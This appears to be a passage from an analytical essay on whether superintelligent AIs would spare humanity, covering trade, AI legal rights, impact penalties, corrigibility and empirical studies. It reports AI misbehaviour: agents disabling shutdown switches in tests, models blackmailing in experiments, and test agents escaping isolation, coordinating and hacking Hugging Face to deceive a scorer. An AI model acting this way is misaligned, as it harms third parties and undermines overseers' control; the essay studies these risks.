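Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania does.

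The example compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries will go on existing and keep what they own. If their relative costs differ, some exchange will benefit both. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on, and the stronger party may gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. In Olson's example, comparative advantage may explain how people can bring the ruler 25, but it is no reason to think the ruler could not get 40 without them.

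Salib and Goldstein argue that whether an AI would trade with people depends on which resource it is short of. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with energy or vaccine formulas, because people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up what it most needs, so it has a strong incentive to take the world's energy supply and let them starve.

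They suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could then use the extra energy to make and run more chips until energy was scarce again. It might also build robots that maintained the servers with less energy than people need. People's comparative advantage is therefore most likely to protect them while chips and robots remain slow or expensive to make.

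Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example by polluting. People might pay it to pollute less, but they would need to have something it wanted. An AI that could get everything it wanted more easily without them would have no reason to accept their offer.

### Would legal rights for AIs make peace pay?

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a legal way of making trade more attractive than war. They start from current law, under which an AI is somebody's property. An owner who finds that an AI has the wrong goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. In their model, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone:

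| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner.

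Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would prevent conflict. People would go on exploiting the AI but treat it better, at some loss to themselves, so the AI might expect them to withdraw the right later. The right may not work even if people honour it. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so 3,999 would not be enough to satisfy both.

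Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought. Peace becomes the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to keep the peace. A side that expects an attack should still attack, but they think that granting the rights would help to signal peaceful intentions.

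The figure of 1,667 assumes that later exchanges are worth as much as earlier ones. No number of exchanges would be enough for a sufficiently impatient agent, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more were needed. If each exchange is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the agent would have to value income a year from now at more than about 80% of income today. More frequent exchanges would lower that percentage.

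A more serious problem is that the model lets the benefits of trade accumulate but gives the winner of a war a single payoff of 5,000. A victorious AI could keep using what it had seized. If that yielded 4 per period and trade yielded 3, peace would never be more profitable than a sure victory, however long the trade continued. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal gives lasting protection only if human labour remains valuable to AIs.

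They support the proposal with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging for groups of people who can gain from one another, but they are weak evidence of how a party would behave if it could replace the other's labour with machines.

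Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AIs of "moderate power", which might win a war with people but would risk heavy losses. If an AI could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade, they say granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They expect that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, partly because people facing defeat could destroy things it wanted. People might even prepare a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. In terms of Olson's example, the AI would then lose more by displacing people than it would gain. The system could also cripple production by accident.

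Their proposal and the threat of punishment both rely on people being able to inflict heavy losses on the AI in a war. Olson's argument does not, since even a helpless population may be worth taxing. But it requires that the ruler gain more by keeping people than by putting their resources to any other use, after accounting for the effort of displacing them. This condition is harder to meet when the ruler is far more powerful than the people, because displacing them takes less effort.

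Granting AIs rights could shift the balance of power, since an AI that can own property can use its wealth to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight, and punish violations severely. They argue that the rights would at worst delay a war that was almost certain anyway, though the delay might make the war deadlier. This argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model, and they admit that others are possible. If an AI without rights would have left people alone, making it richer could create a new danger.

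### Would slight concern be enough?

An AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them without getting anything in return. Paul Christiano has argued that this is fairly plausible, because people care somewhat about weaker creatures and because sparing humanity would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Such an AI would not be strictly indifferent, even if its main goal were to make paperclips.

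An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose less than half a billionth of its energy. MIRI's essay compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. He could easily afford it, but that does not mean he will send the money to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky argues that it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

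Yudkowsky is replying to people who think superintelligences will leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is large. His reply is convincing against that claim, since an indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny benefit for nothing. He says his argument is about AIs that do not care about people, and that if an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

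Christiano's argument therefore still holds, though Yudkowsky does not believe that anyone knows how to make an AI care. If sparing people meant giving up only sunlight, an AI that valued their survival as much as a billionth of its resources would spare them. But it might have to give up more. Early on, the Earth might be almost all the AI had, and leaving it alone could delay everything else. People might also build a rival. For the AI that expected to colonise a billion planets, that risk was an average loss of 500 planets, while a billionth of its resources would be only one. An AI that cared only that much would not leave people free to build a rival, but it might keep them alive under supervision, without control of their future, if that used few enough resources.

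Slight concern can also coexist with a stronger desire that harms the same creatures. People spend money protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. An AI might also care about people in a way they would not recognise as concern, for example by preserving copies of their minds in a single moment of bliss.

Competition between AIs might eliminate any concern for people, because an AI that used resources on them would grow more slowly. Giving up half a billionth of its resources would hardly matter, but leaving people most of the Earth's land and energy at the start could be a serious handicap. The AI couldn't put off sparing people until it had defeated its rivals, as it could with most of its other projects, because people would die in the meantime.

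A single AI that held all the power and cared about people could protect them even if they had no weapons and nothing to sell. If several AIs shared power, the ones that cared would also have to stop the others from taking the Earth.

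## Can an optimiser be designed to leave people unaffected?

An AI that spares people because it can trade with them, or because they could damage it, may stop sparing them when its circumstances change. Designers could instead try to make the AI itself neutral by giving it a goal small enough to finish, penalising it for its effects on the world, or making it follow instructions and accept shutdown.

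### Goals that an agent can finish

Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips may recheck its count forever unless checking has some drawback, even though its goal seems small enough. Its designers could create a drawback by subtracting a little from its utility for the energy each check uses.

*Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* describes a way to penalise an agent for thinking. The designers subtract a little utility for every bit that flips inside the system, and the penalty rises steeply as processing increases. The agent then has to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the penalty. Kulveit means this to work alongside other safeguards, and it would need them, because an agent could avoid the penalty by getting another computer to do its thinking.

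Effort is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose the machine that makes the 32 paperclips needs cooling water. Opening a sluice gate takes one unit of effort and leaves the village without water, while laying a pipe from an uninhabited valley takes a hundred. Penalising effort gives the agent more reason to open the gate.

Another option is a stopping rule, such as "shut down once you are 99.9% sure". An agent that starts out 99% sure and halves its remaining doubt with each check would need only four checks. But the rule doesn't limit what the agent does before it stops. If there is a 1% chance that a villager will walk off with a paperclip before the final count, the agent cannot reach 99.9% without interfering with the villagers. A threshold of 95% would let it stop at once.

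A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. It doesn't need to turn the village into counting equipment, but that plan would also clear the threshold. Its safety therefore depends on how it picks among the plans that are good enough.

### Charging for side effects

Designers could also leave the goal as it is and penalise the agent for disturbing everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

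U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can make up for unlimited disruption.

Suppose the AI at the mill has two plans. Plan one is worth 10 and has an impact of 1. Plan two is worth 11 and has an impact of 50.

| | Task score | Impact | Total if μ = 0.1 | Total if μ = 0.01 |
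|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan one | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| Plan two | 11 | 50 | 6 | 10.5 |

The AI chooses plan one at the higher penalty and plan two at the lower one, switching at μ = 1/49, or about 0.02. If μ is above 10, both plans score below 0, the score for doing nothing, so the AI does nothing.

A cautious designer might start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI did something useful. In this example that would work, because any value between 0.02 and 10 leads to plan one. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range could be far narrower. The designer might try a million settings where the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range and reach one where it is dangerous.

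There may also be no useful range. If plan one had an impact of 46, plan two would start to beat doing nothing when μ fell below 0.22. Plan one would beat doing nothing only when μ fell below about 0.217, and by then plan two would be better. Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that many real tasks are like this, since even the news that the AI had acted might affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

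The impact penalty, R, is difficult to measure because every action changes the future in some way. In one example from "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", an AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this swings a close election. The paper aims not to count that as a large impact, because nobody could have predicted it. It therefore compares how likely various futures are if the AI is switched on with how likely they are if it never is. To make the second case a real possibility, the paper suggests sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

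One version of R describes each future by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a full set of values for these facts, then

R = max over V of | P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI never on) |

Armstrong and Levinstein include so many facts, none of which matters in itself, because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control.

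People would presumably build an AI to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using two low-impact AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. One works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each counts its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so each AI can give its coordinate without expecting any impact, and together they save the world. The trick fails if either can find out that the other is on. The example also illustrates a danger that Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, which is that several AIs could have a large combined effect even though each had counted its own as small.

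### Preserving what the agent could still do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. The agent does not pursue these, but it pays a penalty for an action that changes how well it could pursue them:

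penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s. Breaking a vase lowers Qᵢ for every goal that involves the vase. The agent divides the penalty by a measure of its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts that from its ordinary reward.

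Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent took the shortest path to its goal, pushing a crate permanently into a corner and bumping into a person. An agent using the full method avoided the harmful side effect in all five worlds. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough, presumably because many different goals depend on the same things.

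The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so that the agent will accept shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can keep almost all its options by disabling the switch, which counts as a very large gain. Versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch. A version that looked just one step ahead also disabled it. After one step of doing nothing, it would still have had time to disable the switch, so the penalty for doing so immediately was small.

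*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper's method adjusts λ while the agent runs, using statistical techniques that keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes below a chosen limit. Such a limit would suit an agent that sometimes breaks vases, but it is less reassuring if a single bad outcome could be permanent.

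### Unaffected compared with what?

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and Turner and colleagues show that a badly chosen one can make an agent behave perversely. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the penalty includes changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In one of their tests, an agent with this baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person, although its task did not require this.

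If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as an impact for as long as it stayed intact. To remove that impact, the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

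Turner and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescued vase is then safe, because once it is off the belt, it will stay intact if the agent does nothing.

None of these baselines works well once people rely on the system. Suppose the AI at the mill has managed the village's water for ten years. Each villager gets 150 litres a day, and would have had 100 if nobody had ever switched the AI on. But the villagers have filled in their old wells, so if the AI stopped now, each would get only 40. Impact here is the difference, in litres, between what each villager gets and the baseline.

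| Baseline | Litres at baseline | Impact of continuing | Impact of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never switched on | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| AI does nothing from now on | 40 | 110 | 0 |
| Conditions today | 150 | 0 | 110 |

Under the first baseline, the AI could cut the supply to 100 litres and be scored as having no impact, even though the villagers would lose a third of their water. Under the second, it could abandon them without penalty and would incur the largest penalty for continuing to help them. Using today's conditions as the baseline protects the supply, but it also gives the AI a reason to stop the villagers from digging new wells, much as the agent in the test stopped the pallet.

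The right baseline depends on what the AI's owners owe to people who have come to rely on it, so better measurement would not settle which one to use.

### An agent that accepts correction

A designer who cannot define impact well might settle for a machine that people can correct. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. On the usual definition, it must shut down when asked, not press the off switch itself or stop people from pressing it, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise do its task.

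*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving such an agent a utility function that adds up five weighted scores. From the heaviest weight to the lightest, the scores are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience.

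Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points from truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it waits for approval.

A real agent would learn these scores imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times a combined measure of these errors. With the weights above, and if every irreversible act loses at least half a point for impact before weighting, the constant is 3.2. A combined error of 0.01 would then limit the chance of failure to at most 3.2%.

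His theorem for a series of decisions has much stricter conditions. Each margin between the weights must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor per round and M is the highest total score it can get in one round. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, and M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. With γ that small, the limit on the chance of failure includes a factor that passes a billion by the tenth round. An agent that discounted the future so heavily would also have little reason to resist shutdown.

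Nayebi says his results "qualify" the orthogonality thesis, because only a restricted set of utility functions remains once designers require corrigibility they can verify. This restricts what careful people would build, but it does not conflict with weak orthogonality, which is about which agents are possible. Even in Nayebi's own design, the task can be making paperclips or almost anything else with a bounded score.

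Corrigible agents can also harm people. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the definition of corrigibility for a single decision and still leave people worse off on average. To show that his design benefits them, he has to assume that the human overseer always switches the agent off when its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. He takes these conditions from earlier work, and a comment about that work on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* gives juggling dynamite as an example of what a cautious AI would avoid. The AI that manages the village's water would fail the condition that shutdown does no harm once the wells were gone.

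Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent that a hacker might have altered, whether the agent will ever misbehave, though checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Can an AI with alien motives follow instructions?

Nayebi's proofs assume that an agent has roughly the scores its designers intended. In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith considers what happens if it does not. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current methods to produce AIs with a mix of strange motives, and who argue that the world such an AI would most like to create would be worthless to us. Carlsmith takes this as a reason not to build what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that optimises the whole future and accepts no correction. If an AI follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, the world it would most like to create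 need not be one that people would like.

Carlsmith wants such an AI to judge its actions by what kind of actions they are, as well as by their results. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if it expected that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. The rule excludes some actions, and the AI chooses among the rest on other grounds.

He thinks a filter can tolerate more error than a goal. Image classifiers do not recognise cats as people do, and they misread some pictures that no person would, but they are reliable enough on most new photographs. A small error in a system's concept of a cat matters much more if the system searches all possible images for the most cat-like one.

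Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every case that came up in training but differs from it in some others. The difference is dangerous only if it arises in a situation where the AI could seize power and leads the AI to do so. We can't conclude that this will happen just because the AI's motives are not quite human.

Probably the best reply is *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page Yudkowsky and Soares had already published in their book's supplement. They argue that solving hard problems consists largely of finding unanticipated plans and ways around obstacles. A programmer's rule that makes a task harder is another obstacle, and the AI will tend to get around it using the same thinking that makes it useful. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. They also expect training to produce brittle imitations of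 corrigibility that look right in tests but go wrong as the AI becomes more capable.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page that Raemon (2025) reposted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describes how simple designs fail. Suppose an AI maximises its success at a task until someone presses a button, then maximises how cleanly it shuts down. If it expects a score of 10 from working and 8 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing it. The designers could rescale both scores to 10, but if a furnace then broke and the expected score for working fell to 7, the AI would again have a reason to get the button pressed.

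Carlsmith concedes much of this, including that an AI's rules are more likely to miss a harmful plan when the AI has more routes to power. Suppose a rule has a 99% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks every route is about 90% if there are ten, but less than 0.01% if there are a thousand.

The assumption of independence is unfair to Carlsmith's proposal, because a single instruction can rule out many routes at once. His earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that sabotage, harming people and trying to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. An AI that really aimed to follow its instructions would not look for a loophole.

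One of Carlsmith's readers doubted that training would produce such an AI. The reader expected the AI to aim mainly at finishing its tasks and to obey only superficially, so that an order to stop would be an obstacle. Which of them is right depends on what training produces and on how capable the AI is, since Carlsmith is mainly defending the use of AIs of intermediate ability, with few chances to seize power, to help researchers find safer methods. He calls relying on strange motives in AIs more intelligent than people "extremely dangerous".

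### Indifference or a kind of regard?

An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, with a penalty for effort, is indifferent to people. If it leaves a village unharmed, it does so because it has little use for anything there.

An agent with an impact penalty still has preferences about what happens to people. Of two outcomes that each contain 32 paperclips, it will usually prefer the one in which a village is not suddenly deserted, because an empty village would change many of the facts that the penalty measures. The same penalty discourages it from draining a marsh to free the villagers from malaria. The agent favours people's lives going on as they would have without it, whether or not that is good for them. Another version of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty involves people more directly. It penalises the AI if switching it on changes the expected value of any utility function in a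 large set meant to include everything people might care about. Someone, or perhaps another AI, would first have to describe human interests at least roughly.

Attainable utility preservation comes closest to protecting people without any information about them, because it can work with random auxiliary goals. But it preserves the agent's options, not people's. If the agent locked people in their homes and kept the key, its own options might hardly change. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that led the method to penalise this, but they would then be giving the agent information about what people need.

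A corrigible agent gives weight to one human interest, control over the agent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, AI researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Other approaches treat it as a limit on another aim, such as making the world good, and Harms argues that any such aim gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. Hardly anyone has tested the proposal. If it worked, the AI at the mill would let its owner switch it off at any time. It would also divert the river if the owner told it to, so the villagers would depend on the owner caring about them.

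## What do the goals of present AI systems show?

Training partly determines whether an AI will accept shutdown, keep a narrow goal or come to share human values. Researchers can now study what training produces in capable systems, although these systems all learned in rather similar ways.

### Goals before and after training

Engineers could build the AI at the mill from three separate parts: a model of the world that predicts the results of each action, a planner that searches through possible actions, and a reward function that scores the results. The owner could replace the reward for paperclips with one for thumbtacks, and the other two parts would work as well as before.

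Many systems that learn by trial and error have no such division. Training adjusts a single neural network until its actions earn a high reward. The designers can choose almost any reward before training, but the trained network has no separate goal to replace. A network trained to make paperclips has learned how hot to run the furnace for them, but it may never have learned facts that matter only for thumbtacks. To change its goal, the owner has to train it again.

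Engineers accept this loss of flexibility because full planning takes so much computing power, while a trained network can choose its next action in one pass. Practical systems often combine the two methods.

A trained mind's goal may therefore not be separable from its abilities. This doesn't refute weak orthogonality, because the designers could have trained the network to make thumbtacks from the start.

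Training also makes some goals easier to instil than others. In the video game Minecraft, an agent rewarded only for finishing the game learns very little, because it hardly ever finishes. If finishing took 20 correct choices and a beginner had an even chance of making each one, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Designers get better results by rewarding useful steps such as exploring and collecting resources, but the agent may then pursue resources for their own sake. This counts against strong orthogonality as a description of this way of training, though another method might not have the same difficulty.

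Language models can take on a wider range of goals than a network trained for one task. They learn to continue text by many different people, so they can adopt most goals that a person might plausibly write about. Later training narrows the range. Training on conversation probably makes it easier to produce a friendly model than a ruthless one, and training on long competitive tasks may do the opposite. Experience with chatbots could therefore be a poor guide to how agents that work alone for days will behave.

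### Do more capable models want the same things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to choose the outcome they preferred. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they presented each pair in both orders.

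They fitted a utility function to each model's answers, treating the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

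This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the metal trader's customer. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

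The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities influence more than multiple-choice answers, though the models often chose something else. Neither test shows what a model would do if it could act on its preferences.

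More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two models' lists of utilities rose with scale across different model families. This would be unexpected if intelligence and goals were statistically independent. But the researchers suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. If so, larger models may just be learning the same text more thoroughly. Separating the effect of intelligence from the effect of the data would require training equally capable models on text that expressed very different values.

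The results also bear on indifference. For each kind of good, including human lives, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity. A paperclip maximiser would have a = 0 for lives. OpenAI's model GPT-4o did give weight to lives, but very unevenly. It traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

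These exchange rates are hard to interpret. On the fitted curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from one million to two million, a view that few people would defend. The rates may reflect a pattern in the model's answers to strange questions more than preferences it would act on. Still, they are evidence against GPT-4o being simply indifferent to people.

Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and whether that power was coercive. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power, though a few capable models did not. Models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as one would expect from the argument for goal stability. The researchers add that this result does not show that present models actively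 resist changes to their values.

The models' patience also matters, because an indifferent ruler has more reason to leave its subjects something if it values later income. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kn) for a delay of n months, better than the constant discount rate in Thompson's model. If k were 0.1, money five years away would keep about 14% of its value, compared with 0.3% under a constant rate that matched the curve over the first month.

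In another experiment, the researchers rewrote a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were drawn from US census data. The change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new situations. Developers can therefore alter these preferences, at least towards another set of human preferences.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or manner. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to complete computer code in insecure ways. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this narrow training could make a model broadly misaligned when it answered open-ended questions about power, harm or society. "Misaligned" here means expressing aims that its developers do not want it to have. The effect differs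 from that of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with harmful requests, because a model changed by this training may still refuse them.

The effect, known as emergent misalignment, does not depend on computer code. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in three families of models called Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They could even produce it with a single "rank-1 adapter", a very small addition to a network. One layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a large table, W. The adapter leaves W alone and adds a correction:

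output = Wx + b(a · x)

Here a and b are lists of numbers learned during the fine-tuning. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a and b together contain 8,000. The correction always moves the layer's output along the line of b, and the input affects only the size and sign of the movement. So a change along one line at one point in the network can alter the text a model produces about many unrelated subjects.

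A likely explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned which traits go together. People who knowingly give dangerous advice are often careless or malicious in other ways, and training may more easily make the model resemble such a person in general than teach it one isolated fault.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for this. They tried several training schedules but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the broad change partly follows connections already in the model. But the misalignment varied across questions, so these connections are not a single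 switch between good and evil.

Other work has looked for ways to fine-tune a model without the broad effect, by adding a penalty based on how far the model's output probabilities move. Such a method would weaken the links between the model's values, but it would not show that those links never existed.

If a model keeps its other abilities after a small adjustment turns it against people, this emergent misalignment supports the orthogonality thesis more than it undermines it. Some people treat emergent misalignment as evidence against the thesis because it suggests that nobody can choose a model's values one at a time. But the thesis concerns how values relate to intelligence. A model's values could be tightly linked, and the whole set could still be replaced without making the model less capable.

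### When an assigned goal conflicts with people's interests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026), Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied models that developers had not deliberately made worse. They gave the models considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. Models from every major provider they tested showed at least some willingness to commit acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. In the blackmail experiments, the model had a chance to prevent an imminent event. In extreme scenarios, the models' willingness extended to actions that could have led to someone's death. At publication, Lynch and colleagues knew of no such cases outside experiments.

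The finding of "at least some willingness" is weak evidence about how often models do harm, but it is a strong objection to the view that training on human text, followed by training in good behaviour, reliably prevents it. It is less informative about whether models are indifferent to people, because a model that resorts to blackmail may give the victim's interests no weight, or some weight but less than its task. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by reducing what the model gains from blackmail, since an agent with even slight concern for the victim would stop once the gain was small enough.

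Lynch and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to this kind of language and argues that the AI industry's rhetoric reads intentions into whatever models do. The warning is useful because a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what caused its behaviour. But a system can be an optimiser without having intentions in any richer sense, and blackmail can harm its target whether or not the system has such intentions.

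### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

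OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. According to the test's makers, about 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some that had impossible tasks found a place where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

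Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each agent's work and reject any string obtained improperly. So they looked for a way to deceive it, and some hoped that private data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

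OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI told them the research model was not intended for release. As far as they understood, nobody had built it specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

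According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruders had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it replaced the affected credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

The agents' assigned goal was to pass a test. That goal included neither helping nor harming Hugging Face, but by pursuing it the agents left the company worse off than if the test had never taken place.

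### Were the agents seeking resources?

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
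| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

If the labels are roughly right, the attack is a real example of agents acquiring knowledge and access because these might help with another goal. It also shows agents taking access that belonged to somebody else. One of the most influential agents sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seems to have lost interest, as an agent would if it wanted access only as a means.

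The attack does not show that the agents would have gone on acquiring resources without limit. They could not complete their tasks by the permitted route, so they never clearly had enough. The most important coordinators also stopped running at the same moment, probably because of an outside process.

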